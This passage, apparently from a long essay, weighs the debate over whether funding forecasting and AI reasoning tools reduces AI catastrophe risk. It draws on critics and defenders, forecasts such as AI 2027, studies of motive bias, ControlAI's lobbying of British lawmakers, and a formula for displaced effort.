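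That comparison is the right one for judging the charge against reasoning tools, and it sets a harder test for everyone. Another commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes includes no advance in technical AI safety. If donors funded only work with successes as visible as those on the list, much direct work on risk would lose its funding along with forecasting. Forecasters still have to show results, but a critic can't demand proof from them while accepting good intentions from alignment researchers.

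### What the defenders can point to

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. Rosenberg conceded that forecasting work had had far less influence than its founders hoped, and that typical experts and superforecasters had been underwhelming at predicting AI progress. But Rosenberg said that organised efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had mostly begun only in the last few years, and that the institute itself was just over three years old.

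The most important claim in the reply is that the institute has influenced frontier AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, which include thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, companies must decide how much help with biological weapons a model can give before it needs tighter controls, and the institute has asked experts to forecast how much such help would raise the risk. Rosenberg also said the institute had advised senior US national-security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential. The public evidence is mainly that the *International AI Safety Report*, the think tank RAND and several newspapers have cited the institute's research, which shows that people read it but doesn't show whether they acted differently as a result.

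The best public example of forecasting research influencing a decision is a request for proposals from Coefficient Giving, which offered to fund better tests of AI ability. Participants in the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament had predicted that AI would soon get top marks on most existing tests, and the tournament found that progress on those tests did little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings played a part in its decision, and its public announcement cites the tournament. However, Coefficient Giving already believed in forecasting enough to pay for it, and a cabinet or a company board would be much harder to influence.

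Rosenberg compared the institute with organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics that many people each use a little, so he thought nobody should expect to trace every benefit. For example, governments will probably spend billions on AI's economic effects, which economists and AI researchers forecast very differently. If the institute records both groups' forecasts now, governments can see later which group to trust. Abramovitch accepted that such benefits are hard to measure but thought the institute should try. It could estimate what each changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. Otherwise, he wrote, the same defence would apply to anything with diffuse benefits.

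A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made several forecasting grants, defended forecasting for a different benefit. Though a superforecaster, the grantmaker doubts that donors should pay for still more accuracy, since no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. The grantmaker thinks the better reason to fund forecasting is that it forces an organisation to reason carefully, because staff have to write down a precise question, find out where they disagree and break the problem into parts. Founders Pledge had recently helped start a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security, and almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed beforehand regarded accurate forecasts as a side effect of this reasoning.

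If so, Abramovitch is looking for the wrong evidence, because a think tank could reason better for years without any single forecast changing a decision. But better reasoning should still have visible effects, perhaps fewer failed projects or earlier changes of plan. The grantmaker thought it was too soon to judge, and agreed that the community had been more enthusiastic than the evidence justified.

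The Swift Centre went further in its reply, agreeing that forecasting had probably received too much money and that donors had spent most of it badly, on platforms and research. It said hardly anyone had funded work inside institutions, where it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy and had worked with frontier AI companies. Abramovitch was uneasy about the work with AI companies, since better decisions might simply help them go faster.

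Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the most concrete answer in the forum's discussion of the post. Habryka consults prediction markets every week, and when Abramovitch asked for a decision they had changed, Habryka named several. The threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and the number of emergency bags kept there were based on markets on nuclear war. Habryka had also built a website to text subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%.

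This was the kind of evidence Abramovitch had asked for, though he said it didn't change his mind. The decisions were small, and they concerned surviving a catastrophe, not preventing one. Another commenter pointed out that such markets probably understate the danger, because traders can't spend their winnings if the world ends. If a quarter of nuclear attacks would lead to a collapse that made money worthless, a market price of 3% would correspond to a true chance of about 4%. The bias is much worse for markets on human extinction, because nobody could collect.

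Researchers may already be benefiting more from forecasts than governments are. An economist in the debate now uses forecasts before every experiment to decide how many participants it needs. Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would produce more useful information than asking a crowd. The economist replied that averaging even five forecasts gives much of the benefit of a crowd, and that we know this only because somebody paid for research on forecasting.

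### A forecast that reached powerful people

Critics of forecasting find *AI 2027* the hardest example to dismiss. It is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes it as ending with superhuman agents that can take control from humanity. Popular videos retold the story. One defender of forecasting thought that the US vice president had read it, and the Swift Centre's forecasters had worked on it. This suggests that powerful people do sometimes look at forecasts.

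However, nobody in the dispute named a law or company policy that *AI 2027* changed. The scenario is also quite unlike most of what the donors paid for. A typical forecasting project collects quick probabilities from many people on a precisely worded question and averages them. One of the scenario's authors agreed with Abramovitch that the record of this method "isn't great", and had moved to work that offers new ways of thinking about the future and depends less on particular numbers. People seem to have remembered *AI 2027* because it is a story. A forecasting bot's estimate of "12%" has little of that appeal, although a good bot might help whoever writes the next scenario make it more accurate.

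Influence is also no benefit if the forecast is badly wrong. Abramovitch expects *AI 2027* to be a false alarm that discredits people who warn about AI. In the scenario, robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. He offered to bet that they would occupy less than a fifth of the ocean by the end of 2032. The author who replied also thought such a takeover unlikely by then, with a chance of about one in three, and shared some of the worry about lost credibility.

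The *AI 2027* scenario has so far been more accurate than Abramovitch expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites an estimate that AI has advanced 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Abramovitch could still turn out to be right, because the predictions he finds most outlandish concern later years.

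### The record on AI itself

If donors paid for forecasting partly to see what AI would do, they mostly got forecasts that underestimated its progress. Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

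Some forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and by September 2026 it had scored 94%. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

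These misses are related. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd guessed a pace between the old and the new, and that one misjudgement made several forecasts too low. Accuracy also depends on who is forecasting and what they are asked to forecast. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

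Superforecasters may have done worst because they asked how often similar things had happened before, a habit that usually serves them well. They can look at hundreds of earlier governments to predict whether one will fall, but to predict whether AI will soon do original mathematics, they have to choose what counts as similar, and most of the obvious choices suggest slow progress. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that people had deferred too readily to superforecasters who had no detailed view of AI.

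This is a problem for Rosenberg's defence as well as for the forecasters. If an AI company had trusted superforecasters completely in early 2025 and planned its safeguards around their predictions, the safeguards would probably have come too late. Giving the forecasts more influence would therefore have done more harm. Rosenberg replies that documenting the underestimates is useful and that the institute is trying to identify the people who predict AI best. That could help, but it may take years of scoring. The *AI 2027* author who runs the annual AI forecasting survey reported that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 had scored about as well as those who expected it later.

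That survey at least takes little work to run. Its organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers had added another 20 to 60, but still thought the decision to run it was borderline.

An earlier debate was about whether this kind of forecasting would be worth much even if it were accurate. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, which is about people predicting AI and not about AI systems making predictions, borrowed a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. The rule is that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the process depends on that part. If forecasting makes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

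*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

If forecasting were 10% of the work of making AI safe, doing it twice as fast would speed up the whole by about 5%, and doing it instantly would speed it up by only 11%. The post contrasted forecasters, who mostly weigh existing arguments, with problem-solvers, who try to come up with something new. A community with too many forecasters would do little to improve its prospects, even if it understood them well.

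A forecast can show that people are working on the wrong thing. The argument from Amdahl's law overlooks this because it assumes the remaining 90% of the work is useful whatever the forecasters conclude. If a reliable prediction in 2022 had convinced alignment researchers that they had five years rather than thirty, many of them would have chosen different projects, and the benefit could have been far greater than 11%. The argument is much stronger against adding to the many existing forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, since few readers will change their plans over a difference of a year or two.

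### Can confidential influence count?

Rosenberg's best examples are secret for good reasons. A company won't discuss its weaknesses with a forecaster who might publish them, and an official who used outside advice may not want colleagues to know. Forecasters who insisted on publicity would probably lose the clients who matter most for catastrophic risk. So the lack of a public record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

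A confidential claim of influence isn't strong evidence that the influence did occur, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives a 30% chance that a forecasting group has changed an important decision, and that a group that has done so would claim it 95% of the time. A group that hasn't might well believe that it has, because clients are polite and staff want their work to matter. If such a group would make the same claim 70% of the time, the claim should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 37%. Confirmation from a named official would be much stronger evidence. If officials gave it in 40% of cases where the influence was real and 4% where it wasn't, it would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

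Rosenberg said that the institute has mostly shared the details with its funders and let them judge the value. That may be enough for a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, though the people judging the evidence may also have approved the earlier grants. It can't settle a public argument about whether the whole field deserves its money. Abramovitch, who warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it, offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the secret cases himself. A convinced critic would persuade far more people than a satisfied funder, so the institute would do well to accept an offer like that.

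A better record would have clients write down, before seeing a forecast, what they intended to do and what forecast would change their minds. A reviewer would later compare this with what they did. The reviewer could keep all names secret and publish only the totals, for instance that clients changed their plans after 4 of 60 forecasts. The totals have to include the forecasts that clients ignored, because any group that advises enough people will be able to cite a few successes.

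Even this would show only that decisions changed, and someone would still have to judge whether they improved. One defender of forecasting suggested that the field probably makes war between states 0.1% less likely, a benefit worth about $1 billion a year, and added that no trial could ever confirm this. People could make a similar untestable claim about almost any project with a noble aim, so this one gives a donor no reason to choose forecasting, even though it may be true.

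### Would AI forecasters fare better?

A former chief technology officer of Metaculus wrote in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) that the platform had produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts in over ten years, "with minimal institutional impact". The prospects for AI forecasters depend on why so few institutions used Metaculus's forecasts.

Cost is part of the answer, and AI largely removes it. Alexander noted that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and to let officials upload confidential documents they would never show to a crowd online. A minister's adviser could get a reasoned answer to a precise question within hours.

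Forecasters have also often answered questions that nobody needed answered. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* recommends questions that people disagree on and whose answers would clearly affect what somebody does, but warns that these are very hard to write. AI can produce thousands of questions, but it needs information about which decisions are still open, and usually only the people making those decisions can provide it.

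People may want more than a probability. The former Metaculus officer, who now runs an AI forecasting company, thinks most people would prefer a chatbot's account of an issue to a market price, even if the price were more accurate, because they want explanations and can ask the chatbot follow-up questions. This gives AI an advantage over the older platforms.

None of this helps if leaders don't want to hear the answer. Someone who has sold internal prediction markets to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006 wrote in reply to Abramovitch that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on an accurate forecast often meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. This is one businessperson's account, and clients may not tell a supplier their real reasons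 for leaving. But it comes from long experience, and it suggests that AI would solve the problem of too few participants but wouldn't stop managers from ignoring the forecasts.

If forecasting is useful because of the arguments people have while doing it, as the Founders Pledge grantmaker's defence suggests, an AI system that does all the work could improve the forecast but make the institution worse. A think tank that wanted both the better forecast and the arguments would have to make its staff write their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

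Forecasts find users where someone has money at stake. The *Asterisk* article counted 2,821 markets that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trades, and named energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 war with Iran. Experts had called for weekly markets on COVID-19 cases, but these attracted about $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. A shipping company loses its own money if it misjudges a war. Misjudging an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision, so those who make it have less reason to pay for a good forecast.

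That gap is an argument for charitable funding, and donors have begun to provide it. Coefficient Giving announced in a newsletter that it was seeking projects that use AI to improve forecasting and support sound decisions. Abramovitch is not persuaded by the promise of AI, because people in almost every field can make the same promise. He added that if AI systems turn out to need forecasts, they can make their own, and donors need not worry about it until then.

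AI does make it much easier to test whether forecasts change decisions. The economist who uses forecasts to plan experiments is preparing a randomised trial of this. At, say, $3,000 a question, human forecasts for 400 decisions would cost $1.2 million. AI forecasts should cost very little, so a large foundation could order them for its next 400 grant decisions, show staff a random half and compare the decisions made with and without them. If the two sets of decisions were similar, Abramovitch's argument would be much stronger than it is now. If they differed, donors would know that forecasts can influence people who are willing to use them. Decisions about frontier AI couldn't be tested this way, because they are too few and too costly for those who make them.

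## Comfort as a motive, and what a motive can prove

Because there is so little evidence about whether these tools change decisions, people on both sides often argue about each other's motives. The claim that people build reasoning tools because the work is comfortable is hard to test without a definition of "comfortable".

Work can be comfortable because it is enjoyable, as Abramovitch implied when he called forecasting a game. It can also be comfortable because it suits someone's existing skills, involves no conflict, or has the approval of friends, employers and funders. All four reasons may apply to a person who builds a forecasting bot, but each predicts something different about who does the work and when they stop.

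| Meaning of "comfortable" | Who would build the tools | When they would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | People who already forecast or write software for fun | When the interesting part is over, even if nobody uses the tool |
| Suited to existing skills | Programmers and forecasters, including some who find it dull | When another problem needs the same skills more |
| Free of conflict | People who dislike confronting companies and officials | When the tool starts to give answers that powerful people resent |
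| Approved of | People whose friends and funders admire the field | When the field goes out of fashion, whatever its results |

Suppose a team has built an accurate forecaster and must now spend a year trying to persuade a reluctant ministry to use it. The member who joined for fun will want to build a second forecaster, and the one who dislikes conflict will look for a friendlier customer. The member who wants approval will happily try to persuade the ministry if the team's funder admires that work. The programmer who joined because of her skills may be willing to try but bad at it, and could sensibly hand the job to a former civil servant.

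Her case is hardly a criticism, because an estimate of how much good someone can do has to account for their skills. A fine programmer may achieve more by programming than by lobbying badly. Avoiding conflict is a more worrying motive, because almost anything that would seriously slow an AI company will annoy somebody.

### Easier questions and easier patients

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. They called this attribute substitution. One of their examples was a 1988 study in which Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).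 When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. The students had apparently used their answer about dating to judge how happy they were. The effect in this study was probably unusually large, since Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found in a 2005 review that the order of such questions usually matters much less.

Someone choosing a career in AI safety has to judge whether a project would lower the risk of catastrophe more than anything else they could do, which is very hard. It is much easier to judge whether the project is interesting and has something to do with AI risk, and a person could answer that question while believing they had answered the first. But the students replied within seconds and had nothing at stake, while people choosing a career have months to think, and can write down their comparison and show it to someone who disagrees. That should help, though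 less than it would if they could eventually look up the answer.

There is better evidence that people choose easy tasks when they are busy. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, examined more than 90,000 visits to the emergency department of an American hospital over two years. A nurse assessed how serious each patient's condition was, and doctors then picked their next patient from a shared queue. For each extra patient a doctor was already treating, the odds that the next pick would be an easy case rose by 18%. With one more patient, a doctor who had been picking easy cases 18% of the time would pick them about 21% of the time.

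Easy patients left sooner, so these doctors saw more people in the short run. In the long run, doctors with a stronger preference for easy cases took 5.6% longer per patient than their colleagues, after adjusting for case difficulty. KC and colleagues suspected that these doctors had missed chances to learn. The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), which used six years of data, also linked easier cases to slower learning. This doesn't prove that the easy cases were the cause, since doctors who are already struggling may pick easy patients for that reason.

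It is much less clear whether the doctors did it for comfort. In a laboratory experiment, KC and colleagues had 232 people copy out a text, and made half of them count particular words in a song at the same time. Everyone then chose between an easy and a difficult word puzzle. In the busier group, 14% chose the difficult one, compared with 39% of the others. The 2017 paper attributed this to the good feeling people get from finishing things, and found no evidence that they wanted a sense of progress. The 2020 version attributed it to fatigue and a sense of progress.

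The laboratory data are also open to question. Other researchers have accused the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino, a co-author of the hospital study, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. The accusations led to Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers document their joint work with her. Her co-authors on the hospital study reported that she collected and analysed the laboratory data and that they never had the raw files. She had no part in the hospital data, so the finding that busy doctors pick easier patients is better supported than any account of how doing so makes them feel.

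A doctor makes this choice many times in a shift, tired and with a queue waiting, whereas most people choose a career only a few times in their lives. The study is a poor guide to why someone joins a forecasting project, but a reasonable guide to what they may do after joining, because a builder decides every week whether to fix the interface or to email an official who ignored the last two messages. KC and colleagues also cite research in which people paid off small debts before larger ones that charged more interest, apparently because they liked closing an account. A busy team could similarly spend years on small tasks it can finish, and not learn how to deal with officials, without anyone having decided to avoid the hard part.

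### A suspicious coincidence

Greg Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, makes a careful argument for distrusting convenient conclusions. He imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver tells her that donating to the opera happens to be best for that too.

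Eleanor should be surprised, because even when two qualities tend to go together, the option that scores highest on one rarely scores highest on the other. Fast runners tend to be good throwers, but the fastest runner in a city is very unlikely to be its best thrower, partly because serious athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance matters too, because thousands of people run nearly as fast, and at least one of them will probably throw better. So if someone enjoyed forecasting before hearing about AI risk, then concluded that forecasting was the best way to reduce it, bias is often a more likely explanation than luck.

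The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, or when the two qualities are closely related. Enjoyment and usefulness are probably more closely related for one person than for the world as a whole, because people tend to enjoy what they are good at. "This is the best thing for me to do" is therefore less suspicious than "this is the best thing for the field to do". Qureshi recommends reasoning tools only to the right sort of person, which is a claim of the first kind. Forethought's suggestion that more than half of those working on existential risk might eventually move to risk-reducing AI applications is much closer to the second. The suspicion is also justified only if there is evidence that the person liked the option beforehand. It doesn't apply to someone who had never thought about reasoning tools until they read Finnveden on unforced errors.

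Lewis describes two signs that somebody is defending an old preference. The first is that they stop looking too early. They point out that their favourite has some benefit for the new goal, add that the alternatives are speculative, and never check whether their favourite is any less speculative. The second is that their choices within the favourite area stay the same under the new goal. If animal charities were best because of their effect on the distant future, the best ones for the distant future should often differ from the best ones for animals today. In Lewis's experience, people usually recommend the same charities for both reasons. Likewise, a forecaster who now forecasts to prevent an AI catastrophe should be working on noticeably different questions than before.

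The head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, replied that conference organisers tend to ask someone who works on global poverty to argue that poverty is the most important cause, so a person can look biased when they are only arguing the position they were assigned. She conceded that people who do this often enough may come to believe it. Lewis had admitted something similar, that the decision to stay in medicine probably wasn't based on the merits.

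### The charge of avoidance

Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers on extinction risk, made a much bolder claim about motives in February 2026. He argued that most AI policy organisations worry so much about seeming respectable that they leave extinction out. In his view, a campaigner has to get a politician's attention, inform them, persuade them and get them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest of these steps, because politicians also want to stay alive, but that most of these organisations treat it as the hardest.

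When Alfour explains this to people in AI safety, they usually nod and then propose doing something else. As he sees it, each of their ideas is defensible, but none involves informing lawmakers. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. A programmer can join the safety team of an AI company or, if that seems too compromising, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A policy expert can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour calls the process that keeps producing such alternatives "the Spectre". He blames it on fear, on a community that rewards overly clever plans, and on people's ties to AI companies. He thinks it is powerful because it feels like professionalism to the people doing it.

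Alfour criticises safety testing, interpretability (research into what happens inside AI models) and policy work that avoids the subject of extinction. He doesn't criticise reasoning tools or accuse their builders of using them as a reason to put off telling people about the danger, but his argument would extend to any builders who do. Somebody can also build a forecasting system and write to their member of parliament about the danger.

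He argues that the alternatives were unnecessary because the direct approach worked. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence. But in little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

A critic who went through the names counted about 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons. The rest sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. That member's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, so the direct approach seems to benefit from some of the work that Alfour dismisses. Alfour replied that he had written about avoidance and had not meant the post as a report on ControlAI's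 results, and that the critic had overlooked two House of Lords debates in January. Segerie, a fellow advocate, was impressed by the figures.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that the total had grown to 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were in the Westminster parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were in the Commons, or 7% of its members. Only about three full-time staff did the briefings, and almost half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Both co-authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

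They also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. The closest match was Zero Hour, which has recruited about 45 MPs and peers a year for a climate bill. ControlAI recruited 93 in sixteen months, or about 70 a year, and its subject was much less familiar when it started. But Friends of the Earth's climate campaign collected signatures from 412 MPs and got a law passed within three and a half years, and legislation is the kind of result that matters in the end.

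Another reader of Alfour's post doubted that signatures would lead there, because politicians will sign a vague statement after a short briefing but won't pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless somebody has really persuaded them. The statement that ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign is fairly mild. It notes that Nobel laureates and company leaders want the world to prioritize the risk of extinction, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Some lawmakers have since gone further. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister to back a bill against building superintelligence at all, and that the government refused. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'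 AI*, and bills that a single member introduces in this way very rarely become law.

This record disproves the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen. It doesn't show that the people who made the prediction were avoiding anything, because experts can misjudge a parliament for ordinary reasons. Some reluctance comes from a moral objection to the remedy instead. One reader found the arguments about extinction convincing but disliked the thought of helping governments control computers and invade people's privacy, which might be necessary to enforce a ban. Attributing all hesitation to avoidance would miss this objection.

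Alfour's second argument doesn't depend on results. He thinks it is dishonest for people at AI policy organisations who believe in the extinction risk not to make this very clear to the officials they advise. If he is right, what they did was wrong even if their caution would have worked better. But this argument is about honesty, so it doesn't apply to someone who builds forecasting software and openly explains why.

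### Less pushback

Qureshi, a proponent of reasoning tools, described one of their attractions when answering the worry that they might speed up dangerous AI. Like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Qureshi noted that a builder can go ahead "without a consensus". Qureshi added that building tools will probably meet "less pushback" than trying to slow AI down, because a tool doesn't delay the benefits of AI or threaten any powerful company's profits.

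A critic could read this as an admission that the work is free of conflict, but a charitable reader would take it as a point about tractability. Opponents can block a treaty or delay a law for years, so an approach that nobody opposes is more likely to be finished. Qureshi also presented tools as something to pursue alongside regulation and even campaigns for a pause, not as a replacement.

The right reading depends on what happens when the tool works. Suppose a forecasting system convinces a government that a new AI model is too dangerous to release. The company that built the model loses a lot of money, and its lobbyists will attack the forecast as fiercely as they would attack a safety law. The tool's builders have only postponed the conflict. If they never meet resistance, the tool may not be threatening anyone's plans, which would be a bad sign because it is meant to change them.

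Low resistance is a real advantage when the disaster would be an unforced error, because a company that would itself suffer should be glad of the warning, much as a shipping company is glad of a storm forecast. But where companies understand the danger and race anyway, low resistance is a bad sign, because a tool could change their plans only by making them give up something they want to keep.

The rest of Qureshi's advice makes the work sound hard. Qureshi says that there are few jobs in the area, so newcomers may have to found their own projects, and that they should be ready to leave if something else becomes more pressing. Qureshi also suggests the unglamorous work of joining a government agency or an international body to bring the tools into use there. A person who wanted security and the approval of their colleagues would do better at an established research institute. The work is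 therefore rather uncomfortable in those two of the four senses, although it may still be fun and fairly free of conflict.

### How much a motive can prove

A bad motive doesn't make a conclusion false. A man may recommend a restaurant because his sister owns it, and the food may still be excellent. But his recommendation is weak evidence about the food, because he would have given it even if the food were bad.

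Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI forecasting project is the best use of her next grant. A careful adviser would recommend the project 90% of the time if it were the best use and 5% of the time if it weren't, so this adviser's recommendation should raise her estimate to 67%. An enthusiast would recommend it 90% of the time if it were the best use and 70% of the time if it weren't, so the enthusiast's recommendation should raise her estimate only to about 13%. If the enthusiast would recommend it equally often in both cases, her estimate should stay at 10%.

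The donor's confidence in the project doesn't fall below where it started in any of these cases. Learning that an adviser is biased can remove the support the advice seemed to give, so a donor who had already gone up to 67% should come most of the way back down. But it can't show that the project is bad, because she needs evidence about the project itself to conclude that.

She can also ignore the adviser and examine the argument, which is the same whoever makes it. This works well for claims she can check, such as a forecaster's score, but badly for guesses. The formula for a tool's effect has four terms besides the risk at stake, and nobody can look any of them up. An enthusiast who unintentionally makes each of the four twice as high as the evidence warrants will overestimate the benefit by a factor of sixteen, though every guess will still look reasonable. So it makes sense to worry about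 motives when judging such an estimate, and to ask somebody with no stake in the answer to make the guesses again.

Critics have motives too. Alfour raises money for ControlAI and complains that potential donors kept asking why they shouldn't fund something less controversial. Segerie told readers to allow for a similar interest. Abramovitch is the exception, and his criticism deserves a little extra weight because it goes against his own interest. Lewis warned that accusations of bias are easy to return and soon become personal. Anyone could turn Alfour's accusation against ControlAI, whose briefings produce signatures that staff can count. About half of its meetings with new politicians succeed, and it mostly meets ordinary members of parliament. lgonza found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister over a period in which the AI industry had at least 530. A hostile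 critic could call this a comfortable substitute for confronting the people in power. That would be unfair, because ministers have little reason to see such a small group, but many guesses about why people build forecasting tools are no fairer.

Direct risk work can also be comfortable. Plenty of people find alignment research fascinating, and Wentworth's complaint about easy problems was about that field. One of Alfour's readers described people who love working out how neural networks function and tell themselves they do it to prevent extinction. If comfort discredits a field, it discredits much of alignment research as well as reasoning tools, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A critic would have to show that comfort draws people to reasoning tools considerably more than to alignment research.

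Enjoyment also makes people more productive, up to a point. Someone who gets 25% more done each year in a job they like, and stays for six years instead of three, does two and a half times as much work as they would in a job they dislike. That would justify choosing the enjoyable job even if the other were twice as valuable for the same amount of work, but not if it were ten times as valuable. Since estimates of the value of a reasoning tool can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, enjoyment should usually matter only when choosing between options that otherwise look similar.

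The weakest part of Alfour's case is how he deals with disagreement. He expects some readers to reply that his results apply only to Britain, or that signing a statement is not regulation. He calls these questions fair, but asks such readers to "consider why they are your first thoughts". If he treats agreement as honesty and objection as avoidance of the truth, nothing anyone says could count against him. The same goes for a critic of reasoning tools who treats every defence of them as further proof that the builders are comfortable. The claim about motive is worth arguing about only if some possible evidence could show it to be wrong.

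### Telling comfort from judgement

Lewis suggested studying groups, because any one person's motives are hard to establish. A survey could ask people who build reasoning tools whether their interest in forecasting or this kind of software came before or after their concern about AI catastrophe. If both groups know the field equally well but those who were interested in the tools first rate them much more highly, that would suggest bias. It could also mean that they have learned something the others haven't, so the survey should also ask for predictions, such as which institutions will adopt a tool within a year, to test whether the early enthusiasts know more. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

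Another sign is whether people changed what they worked on after they adopted the new goal, and there is a little public evidence about this. The Forecasting Research Institute concentrates on AI, as one would expect of people who took the risk seriously. Elicit's choice of customers is weak evidence about whether comfort is a motive, because the company needs the revenue.

People who act on judgement should also be able to name a result that would make them stop. ControlAI, for example, began with conventional campaigns, including one on deepfakes, but switched to direct briefings after finding that it couldn't tell whether the campaigns had achieved anything. The *AI 2027* author who moved away from averaging many people's forecasts did something similar. It is hard to find a builder of reasoning tools who has announced what would make them give up, though any of them could easily do so.

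The most direct test would be for a funder to offer two grants with the same pay, length and prestige. One would be for building a more accurate forecasting tool, and the other for spending a year trying to get an existing tool into use at a ministry that doesn't want it. Only people with experience of both software and government could apply, so that skill would not explain their choice. Before choosing, they would estimate how much each project would reduce the risk. Applicants who rated the ministry project higher but still picked the software would have some reason other than impact. To find out whether they wanted interesting work or wanted to avoid conflict, the funder could then offer some of them a third grant, for equally interesting software that was certain to anger an AI company. No funder seems to have tried this.

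## What the work displaces and what would be built anyway

Whether building reasoning tools is a substitute for reducing risk depends on what the builders and their funders would otherwise have done with their time and money, and on what tools other people would have made without them. The criticism is strongest if the builders would otherwise have worked on alignment and an AI company would have sold a similar tool a few weeks later.

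Both comparisons fit into one formula:

*net value = value of the tool × chance that nobody else supplies it in time − value of direct risk work × share of effort displaced*

The value of the tool is how much it would reduce risk if nobody else built anything like it, allowing for the chance that officials ignore it. The value of direct risk work is how much the same people and money would reduce risk if all of them went into alignment, governance or advocacy. The share displaced is the fraction of that effort that would otherwise have gone into direct risk work.

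Suppose the tool is worth 1 and the same effort spent on direct risk work is worth 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). Suppose also that there is a 30% chance nobody else would supply the tool in time, and that a quarter of the effort would otherwise have gone into direct risk work. The project's net value is then 1 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.1. If half the effort would have gone into direct risk work, the net value is −0.1, so the project makes the world less safe even though the tool is worth more than the direct work. The table shows other combinations.

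| Chance that nobody else supplies the tool in time | No effort displaced | A quarter displaced | Half displaced | All displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 30% | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

If the work displaces nothing, it is worth doing even when somebody else will probably supply the tool, though the benefit may be tiny.

The formula holds only if nobody replaces a person who leaves direct risk work. An alignment team that can easily hire someone almost as good loses much less than that person's full contribution. The formula also leaves out the other jobs that builders might leave. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that tools such as automated negotiators may draw talented people away from the rest of AI, which would delay dangerous systems. Forethought expects the overall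 effect on timing to be very small, because the same projects also add to the excitement and investment around AI. Still, if a builder comes from a team that makes models more powerful, many people in AI safety would be glad that the team lost an engineer.

### Plenty of money, too few people

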